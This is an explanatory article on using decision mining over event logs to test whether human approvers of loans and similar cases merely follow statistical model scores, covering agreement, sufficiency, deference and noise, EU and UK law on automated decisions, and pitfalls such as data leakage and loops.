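# Using decision mining to test whether human approvers merely follow model scores

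## Approval steps, model scores and the logs that record them

Banks, employers, police forces and welfare agencies often have a statistical model score a case before a person decides it. For example, a lender's model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and a loan officer sees this score before approving or refusing the loan. The decision is formally the officer's, but the officer may weigh the whole file or only glance at the score, and the records can look much the same either way.

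Decision mining, or decision point analysis, is a technique for learning from such records which data predict the path each case took through a process. *Decision mining in business processes* (Rozinat and van der Aalst, 2006), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, introduced the technique. An analyst can apply it to an approval step to test whether the model's score alone predicts the approver's decision. Even if it does, that would not show that the score caused the decision.

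### One application, six rows

Take an invented application for a loan of €12,000. The applicant fills in a form on the lender's website and a clerk checks the payslips. A model then computes a score of 641. The next morning an approver, the person who formally makes the decision, opens the file with the score on the screen and approves the loan, and the lender's system sends out the contract. If the software keeps a row for every step, the application leaves this behind:

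| Case | Activity | Timestamp | Performed by | Amount (€) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1047 | Register application | 3 March, 09:12 | Website | 12,000 | | |
| 1047 | Check documents | 3 March, 11:40 | Clerk 3 | 12,000 | | |
| 1047 | Score application | 3 March, 11:41 | Scoring model | 12,000 | 641 | |
| 1047 | Open file | 4 March, 10:05 | Approver 7 | 12,000 | 641 | |
| 1047 | Decide application | 4 March, 10:09 | Approver 7 | 12,000 | 641 | Approve |
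| 1047 | Send contract | 4 March, 10:10 | Loan system | 12,000 | 641 | Approve |

Put the rows of a few thousand other applications underneath and the result is an event log. Each row is an event. Most tools for analysing such logs need three things in it, according to van der Aalst, in *Process Mining*: a case, an activity and a timestamp. The case is whatever moves through the process, here application 1047, though in another log it could be a patient or a speeding ticket. The activity is the step that someone or something carried out. The timestamp is the moment it happened, and it puts the rows in order. Anything else in the row, such as the amount or the score, is an attribute. (Van der Aalst counts the case, activity and timestamp as attributes too; here the word means the data beyond them.)

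Timestamps deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because they can be too coarse to show the order of events. Van der Aalst reports that in one public log from a Dutch academic hospital, 85% of the events have the same timestamp as the event before, because many rows record only a date. If a lending log had the same problem, nobody could show from the timestamps alone that the score came before the decision.

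A process model is a diagram of the steps in a process and the orders in which they can occur. Someone may draw it by hand to prescribe how the work should be done, or an algorithm may derive it from the log to describe how the work was done. A decision point is a place where the diagram forks and a case takes one of several branches. Application 1047 reached one just after "Decide application", where one branch leads to "Send contract" and the other to "Send refusal".

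Real logs are larger, and they may not show whether a person or software performed a step. For a contest at the *13th International Workshop on Business Process Intelligence 2017* (Eindhoven University of Technology, 2017), a Dutch financial institute released the history of every loan application it received in 2016. The log contains 31,509 applications and 1,202,267 events, or about 38 per application. Each event has an identifier for the user that caused it, but the 149 identifiers stand for "employees or systems of the company". *Process mining on the loan application process of a Dutch Financial Institute* (Blevi, Delporte and Robbrecht, 2017), which won the contest's professional category, treats the identifiers as persons, but also notes that User_1 performed far more activities than any other user. A software account could produce that pattern, but the count alone doesn't prove that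 User_1 is one.

According to Blevi and colleagues, this log records a credit score only in the row where the bank creates an offer, so an application turned down before any offer has no recorded score. None of the attributes they list shows whether an employee had the score on the screen when deciding.

### Three ways to take the same branch

Process models usually show the fork after "Decide application" as a diamond with two arrows leaving it. The diamond looks the same whether the decision is made by software, by a person who can see the score, or by a person who can't.

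When software makes the decision, it compares the score with a cut-off. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US bank regulator's manual with pages dated 2007, defines the cut-off as the score below which a bank will not extend credit and at or above which it will, assuming that a higher score means a safer borrower. Banks choose the cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives a typical example of automated decision-making (ADM). A retail bank's system profiles a customer's spending and repayments and immediately decides whether to offer a higher credit limit. Nobody looks at the individual case unless the customer challenges the outcome.

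An approver who sees the score can depart from it. The same guidance describes an HR manager who warns an employee about lateness after an automatic clocking-in system flags the late arrivals. The manager reviews the system's data and decides whether to issue the warning. Application 1047 appears to be a case of this kind.

A lender may also compute a score without showing it to the approver, perhaps because it uses the score only for pricing or forecasting losses, or because it is testing a new model. The log would still contain a "Score application" row before every "Decide application" row. An approver who never saw the score cannot have followed it, but their decisions would often match it anyway, since the model and the approver both worked from the same application.

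One process can combine automated and human decisions. The FDIC notes that some banks set a cut-off band, a range of scores within which a person reviews the application and uses judgement, and let software decide the rest. Only the cases within the band show how approvers decide, so pooling all the cases overstates how often they agree with the model. Suppose that software decides 800 of 1,000 applications and that approvers go against the model in 40 of the other 200. The decision matches the model's in 960 of all 1,000 cases, or 96%, but in 160 of the 200 that approvers handled, or 80%.

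### The notation

Six letters keep the ingredients of an approval apart. The right-hand column continues the invented application, for which the lender's cut-off is 620.

| Letter | What it stands for | Application 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| S | Score: the number the model gave and the approver saw | 641 |
| R | Recommendation: the action S implies at a fixed cut-off | Approve |
| D | Decision: what the approver decided | Approve |
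| X | Recorded case data: what the log holds about the case apart from the score | Amount of €12,000, documents checked |
| U | Unrecorded information: what the approver knew and the log does not hold | A phone call in which the applicant mentioned a new job |
| Y | Later outcome: what eventually happened | Whether the applicant repays |

R is coarser than S. Scores of 641 and 790 both give "approve" at a cut-off of 620, but an approver may well treat an applicant who barely passed differently from one who passed easily.

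The lender's software determines whether a factor falls in X or U, largely regardless of how much the factor matters to the decision. If the system had a field for notes on phone calls, the new job would move from U to X. In *Decision Discovery in Business Processes*, a survey of decision mining methods, De Leoni and Mannhardt acknowledge that workers may base decisions on contextual factors that the system does not encode. These factors are missing from the log, so no analysis of it can recover them.

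Y is also incomplete, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay or default. Developers of scoring models fill this same gap, as the FDIC describes, with assumptions about how refused applicants would have performed.

### Agreement and override

An approver agrees with the model when D equals R and overrides it when D differs from R. The agreement rate is the number of agreements divided by the number of cases the approvers decided. For lending, Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* calls an override low-side if it treats the applicant more favourably than the algorithm would have, and high-side if it treats the applicant less favourably.

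A single agreement rate can hide whether approvers override recommended approvals or recommended refusals more often. For example, a model might recommend approving 700 of 1,000 applications and refusing the other 300. If approvers refuse 10 of the 700 and approve 20 of the 300, the agreement rate is 97%, but they have overridden 1.4% of the recommended approvals and 6.7% of the recommended refusals.

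Some agreement also occurs by chance. If a model recommends approval in 90% of cases, and an approver approves 90% of cases for reasons unrelated to the score, the two will still agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. An agreement rate of 85% would then be only three percentage points above chance.

An agreement rate in the high nineties still makes people suspect that the approver is a formality. If the approver nearly always makes the decision the cut-off implies, it seems the lender could let the software decide and lose almost nothing. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by the auditing organisation Eticas, makes this inference about the system Spanish police use to assess the danger to victims of gender-based violence. An officer marks each of 35 indicators as present or not present, a formula turns the answers into one of five risk levels, and the level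 determines the protection a woman receives. Officers can raise the level by hand but leave it unchanged in 95% of cases, from which Eticas concludes that the system makes the decision.

The 95% agreement rate does not show that Eticas is right about VioGén, though it may be. Officers who accept whatever level appears would produce that rate, but so would officers who would mostly have chosen the same level unprompted. The officers had also judged every indicator themselves before the formula ran, so the score already reflected a good part of their view of the case. The figure is also old. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study.

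The ICO had better evidence on recruitment because it asked how managers made their decisions. It spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the law firm Keystone Law (2026). Most employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, since hiring managers looked at the candidates' scores and chose by hand who went forward. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager trained to review every score concentrates on the "green" candidates and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of red candidates a rubber stamp, even though the manager clicked the button for each one.

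So approval may be a formality for cases on one side of the cut-off and involve real consideration on the other, even for the same manager on the same morning. This is a good reason to split the agreement rate by recommendation before interpreting it. Whether approval is a formality also matters in law. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator has long warned that a decision may count as solely automated if approvers routinely agree with the model and there is no proof that they genuinely assessed the case.

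People who see model scores do not always follow them. The child welfare caseworkers in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* attributed their disagreements with the model to its overemphasis on historical data and its failure to account for context, and they were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. If a log from such an office showed high agreement between decisions and scores, it would be more natural to infer that the caseworkers' own judgement matched the scores than that they had deferred to the model.

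Regulators also disagree about what a low override rate indicates. The FDIC expects banks with a sound scoring system to override it with considerable caution, and regards a high volume of overrides as equivalent to having no cut-off score. It allows for a temporary rise, for instance while staff are gaining confidence in a new system. An agreement rate of 97% could therefore reasonably reassure a bank examiner and alarm a data protection officer.

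How much anyone can learn from the log depends on what the organisation chose to record. The ICO's *Human review* asks organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. A lender that did this, and whose approvers overrode the score in 30 of 1,000 applications, would have reasons for those 30 decisions. The suspicion that approvers merely follow the score concerns the other 970, for which the log may contain only a score, a decision and two timestamps a few minutes apart.

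## Stating what it means for an approver merely to follow the score

The complaint that an approver just follows the score can mean at least four things. Each needs different evidence, and one can be true of an approver while another is false. In the list below, P(A | B) is the probability of A among cases where B holds, and D(s) is the decision the approver would have made on the same case if the screen had shown the score s.

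1. Agreement: the decision usually matches the recommendation. P(D = R) is close to 1.
2. Sufficiency: the score alone predicts the decision about as well as the score and the recorded case data together. P(D | S, X) ≈ P(D | S).
3. Deference: a different score would have brought a different decision. D(s) is "approve" for a score above the cut-off and "refuse" for one below it, although nothing else about the case has changed.
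4. Noise: the approver's overrides carry no information about the later outcome. P(Y | S, D) = P(Y | S).

The formula for noise needs no separate symbol for an override because S determines R, and comparing D with R shows whether the approver departed from it.

### Agreement without sufficiency

To check agreement, an auditor needs only the score, the decision and the cut-off in force that day for every case an approver decided. If a lender raised the cut-off from 600 to 620 in June and the auditor applies 620 to the whole year, every approval at 610 in May will wrongly look like an override.

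Suppose a model recommends approving 700 of 1,000 applications and refusing the other 300. The approver follows 960 of these recommendations but refuses 40 applicants whom the model would have approved. These 40 are the only self-employed applicants who have traded for less than a year. The agreement rate is 96%, so agreement holds. But the score doesn't help predict which 40 the approver will refuse, while anyone who knows both the score and how long each applicant has traded can predict all 1,000 decisions. Sufficiency fails because the approver applies a lending policy as well as the score.

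The example also shows why "about as well" needs a definition. The score-only model predicts 96% of the decisions correctly and the full model, which uses S and X, predicts 100%, a difference that could fairly be called small. But the full model predicts all 40 overrides correctly, and the score-only model predicts none of them.

### Sufficiency without deference

To test sufficiency, an auditor compares the two models on cases that were not used to fit them, using X as it stood when the approver decided. The result depends on what the lender recorded. If the lender had no field for trading history, the same 40 refusals would look random and sufficiency would seem to hold.

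Sufficiency doesn't require agreement either. If the lender's cut-off is 620 but an approver privately requires 700, the approver overrides every recommended approval with a score from 620 to 699. The score still predicts every decision the approver makes.

Now imagine an approver who never looks at the score. They refuse anyone whose loan repayments would exceed 40% of income and approve everyone else. The model's score happens to fall steadily as that ratio rises, and it drops below 620 just as the ratio passes 40%. Every decision matches the recommendation, and sufficiency holds because once an analyst knows the score, the rest of the file doesn't help predict the decision. But the approver isn't deferring to the score, because they would still have approved application 1047 if a fault had put 500 on the screen.

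Real scores combine many inputs, so the match would be looser, but an approver who reads only the score could still produce exactly the same log. A longer log wouldn't help, since every additional row would fit both explanations.

### Deference without noise

Whether an approver deferred to the score depends on how they would have decided the same case with a different score, but they decide each case only once. An auditor therefore needs scores that differed for reasons unrelated to the applicants, such as a scoring error. Even then, the auditor can usually estimate only how many decisions depended on the score, not which ones.

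Deference isn't misconduct in itself. A lender buys a score to change some decisions, and it is reasonable for an approver to decide a borderline application by the score. The size of the change in score matters because it would be more worrying if an approver who accepted a strong file at 641 would have refused the same file at 500 without asking why the score was so low.

An approver can defer to the score and still use other information. For example, one who requires a minimum score of 620 from employees and 680 from the self-employed uses both S and X. A different score would change many of this approver's decisions, so deference holds in those cases, but sufficiency fails.

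An approver can defer nearly all the time and still override well. Suppose an approver would have followed the score, whatever it was, in 980 of 1,000 cases. In the other 20, the model recommended refusal, but the approver granted the loan after the applicant mentioned a new job on the phone. The model predicts that 30% of borrowers with those scores will default, which would be 6 of the 20, but only 1 does. If the model's prediction was accurate and the 20 were typical of borrowers with their scores, the chance of so few defaults would be less than 1%. So the noise claim is false for this approver, even though deference holds in 98% of cases.

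Checking overrides against outcomes is usually harder than in this example. Refused applicants have no Y, so a lender can't directly compare its overrides with its agreements at the same score. The example avoids this problem by assuming that the model's predicted default rate is accurate. A lender could instead approve a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays, but that costs money.

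In other fields the decision changes the outcome. When an officer raises a risk level in VioGén, the woman receives more protection. If no violence follows, the override may have prevented it or may have been unnecessary.

Even a reliable finding of noise wouldn't prove that an approver was careless, because they may have read every file closely and found nothing that improved on the score. If an approver never overrides the score, the auditor has nothing to test.

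### What the court found in SCHUFA

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review" (cited in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

The leading case on scores is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked the agency for the data it held, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the rest as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The Court held that producing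 the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court relied on the referring German court's factual finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". In symbols, P(D = refuse | S is poor) is close to 1. This supports the agreement claim, but only for recommended refusals.

A bank can refuse almost every applicant with a poor score and still have an unremarkable overall agreement rate. Suppose that 100 of a bank's 1,000 applicants have poor scores, and it refuses 98 of them. It approves 600 of the 900 with adequate scores and refuses the other 300 because their incomes are too low. The bank's decisions match the score in only 698 of 1,000 cases, or about 70%. Knowing applicants' incomes would also greatly improve an analyst's predictions of the bank's decisions, so sufficiency fails.

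The finding also doesn't establish deference, since a bank might have refused many of the same people after seeing unpaid debts in their files. The Court nevertheless used causal language in its judgment, writing that the lender "draws strongly" on the score and that the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit. It took the first phrase from the German court's question, so it didn't have to work out how to establish that a lender draws strongly on a score. The German court had also said, more broadly, that the score normally determines whether and how a lender contracts with someone, which covers good scores too.

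The Court of Justice of the European Union also had a legal reason for its conclusion. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank generally couldn't explain it, because it lacks the information. This is a good argument about who owes an explanation, but it doesn't set a threshold for when a lender draws strongly on a score. An auditor who wants to show that a particular lender does so should try to establish deference. A very high refusal rate at poor scores is a reason to look for deference.

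A more recent enforcement case offers little guidance on an approver who opens each file and nearly always agrees with the score. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers, and Uber has appealed. The company's systems deactivated accounts automatically over suspected fraud or low customer ratings.

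### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) changed the UK's version of the rule. Since 5 February 2026, a decision there has been solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new rule isn't retroactive, so an auditor whose log spans the change has to treat decisions made before and after it separately.

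For most lenders, then, a decision is no longer unlawful merely because the approver adds nothing. The lender must still give the applicant the safeguards listed in the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026): information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

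A parallel rule in the *Data Protection Act 2018* covers police forces and defines a solely automated decision in the same way. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which here means using software to evaluate a person from their data. Ministers can also make regulations specifying cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement, so the legal test could change even if approvers work as before.

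The ICO published draft guidance on the general rule on 31 March 2026. It expects the person involved to:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can have an actual impact on the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
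- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should apply these criteria to every decision they make about someone. Occasional spot checks aren't sufficient, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. The person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record that involvement. Designing the system or only typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

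"Actual impact" is the criterion closest to the four claims. It is more sensible to treat it as a test of whether the approver would have departed from the recommendation if the file had given them reason to. Deference bears on this directly, because if an approver would have accepted any score on the same file, their review contributed nothing to the outcome, even if they spent ten minutes on it. The criterion is easy to misread as requiring an override, since the outcome would have been R if the software had applied the cut-off by itself. On that reading, every agreement is a failure of human involvement. The ICO can't mean that, since it counts the HR manager in its lateness example as meaningfully involved, although that manager did what the data pointed to.

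The regulator published its report on recruitment tools on the same day. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the report's key finding that many employers using automated recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions". The manager in the report's case study defers in a way that an auditor could easily miss, because the colour determines how much attention a candidate gets. If the candidate marked red had been marked green, the manager would have given them a proper review and perhaps an interview.

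The guidance on AI and automated decisions is still a draft. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later in the year. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's government notice *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The new body's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists the guidance as forthcoming.

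The draft chapter that defines meaningful involvement sets no acceptable agreement or override rate, and it doesn't ask organisations to monitor either. The regulator separately advises logging overrides and their reasons, which would give an auditor data but no threshold. In recruitment, the regulator wants monitoring for bias, including regular testing and monthly reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. An organisation that monitors its agreement rate must therefore choose its own threshold and defend it.

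### Over-reliance in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with approvers' reliance on models. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output.

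These provisions concern what approvers are able to do. A lender's approvers might have a clear warning about automation bias and a working override button, and still defer to the score in every case. That would give an auditor good reason to ask whether the warning worked, but it wouldn't by itself prove that the provider had broken Article 14.

Over-reliance is also narrower than deference. An approver who follows an accurate score may be relying on it to the right degree. To show over-reliance, an auditor needs cases in which the score was wrong, the file contained some reason to doubt it, and the approver followed it anyway. Identifying these cases requires evidence of deference and an independent standard for the right decision, such as Y or a second opinion from someone who hasn't seen the score.

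Article 14 doesn't yet apply to loan approvals. An amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets 2 December 2027 as the date for credit scoring systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from a leasing industry body, confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A model already on the market before that date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, so a bank could keep an old scoring model outside Article 14 for years. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

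Auditors also lack an official method for testing compliance. Standards bodies had published one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026.

### Fixing the claim in advance

An auditor who tests all four claims and then decides which one matters can reach almost any conclusion. For example, a lender with a 97% agreement rate whose few overrides turn out well could cite the agreement rate to a bank examiner as proof of discipline, and the overrides to a data protection officer as proof of independent judgement. Both figures may be correct, but neither shows whether the approvers would have followed a wrong score. The auditor should therefore write down the purpose, the claim and the threshold before looking at the results.

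| Purpose | Claim | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how many decisions would change if software applied the cut-off | Agreement | The acceptable rate for recommended approvals and for recommended refusals |
| Choose which teams to investigate more closely | Sufficiency | Which recorded data to include, and how much better the full model must predict |
| Judge whether a lender draws strongly on a score, or whether approvers affect the outcome | Deference | How large a change in score to consider, and what share of decisions it must change |
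| Judge whether overrides improve decisions | Noise | Which outcome to use, how long to wait for it, and what to compare the overrides with |

Decision mining is better suited to testing sufficiency than the other claims, because the log contains most of the data the test needs. Sufficiency is also the claim that people most easily mistake for deference. If the concern is legal, an auditor can use sufficiency to decide where to look, but should say at the outset that a positive result won't prove that the score caused the decisions.

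None of the four claims covers everything in the UK regulator's draft criteria. For example, two offices might each have handled 500 cases last year, with approvers agreeing with the model every time. In the first office, an approver can override the model with a single click. In the second, the software rejects any override without a supervisor's password, and the supervisor has told staff not to ask for it. The two offices' logs could be identical, but only the first office's approvers have authority to alter the decision.

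Overrides would be some evidence of authority, since they show that approvers could depart from the model at least sometimes. They wouldn't show competence, because an approver who understands the model's weaknesses might have the same override rate as one who overrides whenever the queue is short. Good outcomes after overrides would help to tell the two apart, but an approver can make good decisions about borrowers without knowing how the model works or where it fails, and the regulator expects approvers to understand both.

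Statistics also describe groups of cases, whereas the draft criteria apply to every decision. Suppose an auditor established that approvers had exercised their own judgement in 90% of cases. The other 10% could still be solely automated, and the auditor couldn't tell from the figure whether application 1047 was one of them. To answer that, the lender would need to show what approver 7 was allowed to do on 4 March, what training they had received, and what they considered in the four minutes between opening the file and approving the loan.

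## Building a table of decisions from the event log

To compare the score-only model with the full model, an analyst needs a table with one row per decision. In the event log, application 1047 has six rows, although approver 7 made only one decision about it. Each row of the new table shows what the approver decided (D), along with the score (S) and the other recorded case data (X) as they stood at the time of the decision. A mistake in building this table can make approvers who follow every score look independent, or make the score look irrelevant when it isn't.

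### The 2006 method

Rozinat and van der Aalst demonstrate their method on an insurance company that handles liability claims. The company registers a claim and then either checks everything or checks only the policy. Next it evaluates the claim, and it either rejects the claim or approves and pays it. The analyst builds the table in three steps:

1. Find the places where the process model splits. Rozinat and van der Aalst use a Petri net, a diagram in which a token moves from place to place as a case progresses. A place with several arrows leading out of it is a decision point, because only one of the activities that follow can take the token.
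2. Work out which branch each case took. The log doesn't state this directly, so the analyst looks for the first activity of each branch. A claim with a "Check all" row took the full check.
3. Make one row per case. The last column holds the branch, and the other columns hold only attributes that activities wrote before the case reached the decision point.

A learning algorithm then searches the table for a rule that predicts the last column. For the insurance company, it finds these:

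| Decision point | Branches | Attributes written by then | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| After registration | Check all, or check only the policy | Amount, customer number, policy type | Check all if the amount exceeds 500 and the policy type is "normal" |
| After evaluation | Issue payment, or reject | Amount, customer number, policy type, status | Issue payment if the status is "approved" |

The rule about checks shows that "premium" customers do not get the full check, however much they claim. Rozinat and van der Aalst suggest this may be because those customers give guarantees.

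With this method, the analyst still has to choose the attributes. The customer number, for example, is unique to each customer, so an algorithm could use it to memorise the decisions in the log without learning a rule that applies to new customers. The analyst should use it only to identify rows and leave it out of the predictors.

### A decision inside an activity

The rule about payments is even more accurate, since status predicts every payment and every rejection. But the evaluator recorded that status at the end of "Evaluate claim", so the rule means only that the company pays the claims it has approved. It correctly describes how claims move through the process but does not explain why the evaluator approved some claims and rejected others.

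That choice happens one step earlier, inside "Evaluate claim". Every claim goes through this activity, so the diagram has no split there and the method never builds a table for it. The diagram has two splits just after the evaluation, because the company handles the payment and another approval step in parallel. An analyst who works through the decision points would therefore miss the evaluation itself and study its consequences twice.

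In *Towards a Holistic Discovery of Decisions in Process-Aware Information Systems*, De Smedt, Hasić and colleagues (2017) criticise decision point analysis for missing decisions that aren't followed by a split in the process. In their insurance example, an activity called "Determine risk" uses a liability score and a risk category to produce a risk score. The process doesn't split there, so decision point analysis can't discover how the risk score depends on the other two attributes. They propose looking at each activity's inputs and outputs, and counting an activity as a decision if it uses some attributes to produce another, whether or not the process splits afterwards.

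The analyst can fix this by making status the column to predict and using only attributes that existed before the evaluation: the amount, the policy type and which check the company carried out. In the lending example, the column to predict is the decision that approver 7 recorded in the "Decide application" row. The choice between "Send contract" and "Send refusal" follows from that decision. If the analyst predicted this later choice and left the recorded decision among the attributes, the decision would predict every branch and the score would appear to add nothing, even if the approver had followed the score blindly.

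### Attributes that arrive too late

Status is an example of leakage, in which a predictor contains information that arose only with the decision or after it. Leakage is especially dangerous in a test of sufficiency because it usually favours the full model. If X includes a copy of the decision, the full model will predict every override, and the auditor will conclude that approvers relied on something besides the score.

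Columns that copy the decision rarely have names that make this obvious. A contract number exists only for approved loans, so its presence reveals the approval. If a lender follows the ICO's advice and records a reason for each override, the reason field is filled in only for overrides and therefore identifies them. Durations can also reveal the decision. Rozinat and van der Aalst mention in *Decision Mining in ProM* that analysts can add times calculated from the log, including the total time a case took. For an approved loan, that total includes the days the applicant spent signing the contract.

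By default, ProM's *Decision Miner*, the software for the 2006 method, uses only attributes from activities before the decision point, which offers some protection against including later data. The user can widen this to the whole case, including data set after the decision (Rozinat, Mans and colleagues, 2007, *Discovering colored Petri nets from event logs*). There is no good reason to choose that option when testing approvers.

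The default setting can't help if the lender's system puts a late value in an early row. The Dutch log of loan applications from 2016 shows how this can happen. *Process Variability Analysis over Offers* (Bolt, 2017) lists "Selected" and "Accepted" among the attributes of each event in an offer's history, so they are present from the moment the bank creates the offer. But according to a reply in the ProM forum thread *Meaning of Columns Selected and Accepted*, "Selected" marks the offer that the customer signed, and "Accepted" records whether the offer is still acceptable, which can change when a payslip shows that the customer earns too little. Both fields therefore contain information that the bank couldn't have had when it made the offer.

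The "Accepted" label is also a poor guide to an offer's final outcome. Bolt found that 30,136 of the 42,995 offers were marked as accepted, but many of these ended in refusal or cancellation, so Bolt counted an offer as accepted only if it reached the "Accepted" state.

The credit score in the same log is also suspect. Bolt found that customers with a score above 0 always accepted the offers they returned, whereas most of those with a score of 0 refused or cancelled. About 64% of offers have a score of 0, which Bolt assumes to mean that the bank hadn't yet rated the customer. But a credit score can hardly guarantee that a customer will want the loan. The bank's system may instead have kept scores only for offers that went through, so that a score above 0 would show that the customer had already accepted. We can't tell from the log which explanation is right.

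An analyst should ask for the change history of each field, which shows when the system wrote each value. Without one, it may help to export some undecided applications now and again after approvers have decided them. If a value in an old row has changed, the system overwrites that field, and the analyst should leave it out.

Timestamps can also be too close together to show the order of events reliably. *Process Mining-Driven Optimization of a Consumer Loan Approvals Process* (Bautista, Wangikar and Akbar, 2012) analyses a Dutch bank's log in which three other status rows accompany each of the 2,246 approvals, in random order. An attribute from a row written within seconds of the decision could be something the approver saw or a result of the approver's click. Unless the lender can explain the order, it is safer to leave such attributes out.

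### Loops, unlogged steps and repeated names

The basic method assumes that each case passes a decision point once and leaves an unmistakable trace. Real processes repeat steps, skip the logging of others and sometimes use one name for two activities. Rozinat and van der Aalst distinguish three ways in which a loop can affect the table, all of which could occur at a lender:

- The decision is inside a loop. An approver refuses a loan of €12,000, the applicant asks for €9,000 instead, and the approver decides again. Each decision needs its own row.
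- One of the branches contains a loop. After an approval, the lender sends a contract, corrects a misspelt name and sends it again. Only the first "Send contract" row is evidence of the approval.
- The decision is whether to go round again. Every application gets one document check, and the approver may then order another. The initial check involved no choice, so only the later ones count.

ProM's "Loop-split Log" button turns a case with several decisions into several cases. This matters because the software uses the last value of each attribute. If the analyst left the renegotiated loan as one case, the table could pair the refusal of €12,000 with the later amount of €9,000. After splitting, the analyst should keep the original case number, because two decisions about the same applicant are not independent.

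Unlogged steps make it harder to tell which branch a case took. Some lenders' software might write a row when it sends a contract but none when the approver refuses. Rozinat and van der Aalst handle such gaps by following the branch to the next logged activity. If the branch joins another one first, they drop it from the analysis, because the next activity could have followed either. In one of their diagrams, this leaves only two of four branches. If a lender's refusals go straight to "Close file", an activity that approved loans also eventually reach, the method would drop every refusal.

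If a lender logs both contracts and refusals as "Send letter", an analyst has to tell them apart by a later step that occurs in only one branch, such as "Pay out loan". Counting every application without a payout as a refusal would wrongly include people whom the approver accepted but who took a loan elsewhere.

If the log has a field for the approver's decision, an analyst can skip most of this work and use the branch mainly to check the field. If the field contains "approve" but the lender sent a refusal, someone may have reversed the decision later, or the field may be wrong.

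### Aligning the log with the model

Even if the branches are right, a row may contain the wrong attribute values because someone skipped a step or did it late. In 2013 de Leoni and van der Aalst extended decision mining to handle this, using an alignment, which matches the steps in the log with the closest sequence of steps the process model allows.

De Leoni and Mannhardt explain the method with a lending process in which an employee should verify each credit request before anyone assesses it. For the customer they call TH25, the log has no verification, and the alignment looks like this:

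| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Credit request | (nothing) | Simple assessment | Inform customer |
| Model | Credit request | Verify | Simple assessment | Inform customer |

The alignment adds the missing verification step but sets its result to null, meaning the value is missing, because the log doesn't show what the verification would have found. The process requires a new verification after each renegotiation. If an employee skipped it, the basic method, which doesn't use an alignment, might reuse the result of the earlier verification, which would be a worse error than a missing value.

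Late steps are harder to repair. For customer TH26, an employee carried out the simple assessment two days before a colleague recorded a failed verification. Two equally small repairs would make the trace fit the model. The first adds a verification with a null result before the assessment and ignores the late one. The second ignores the recorded assessment and adds a new assessment after the verification, as if the employee had chosen it knowing about the failure. De Leoni and Mannhardt argue that the late result should not count, yet the alignment they print uses the second repair. An analyst should therefore inspect the alignments around the decision and configure the software to keep the decision row in place and adjust the steps around it.

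The method can also recover refusals that the log does not record. The analyst adds an unrecorded step for refusals to the process model, and the alignment inserts it into each case that needs it. Because the alignment would also insert a refusal into applications that are still open or that the applicant withdrew, the analyst has to remove those first.

De Leoni and Mannhardt warn that discarding all cases that don't fit the process model, though easier, can leave too few cases if most of them deviate slightly. In a test of approvers, it could also remove many of the overrides, because an approver who doubts a score may depart from the standard sequence by phoning the applicant or asking for another payslip.

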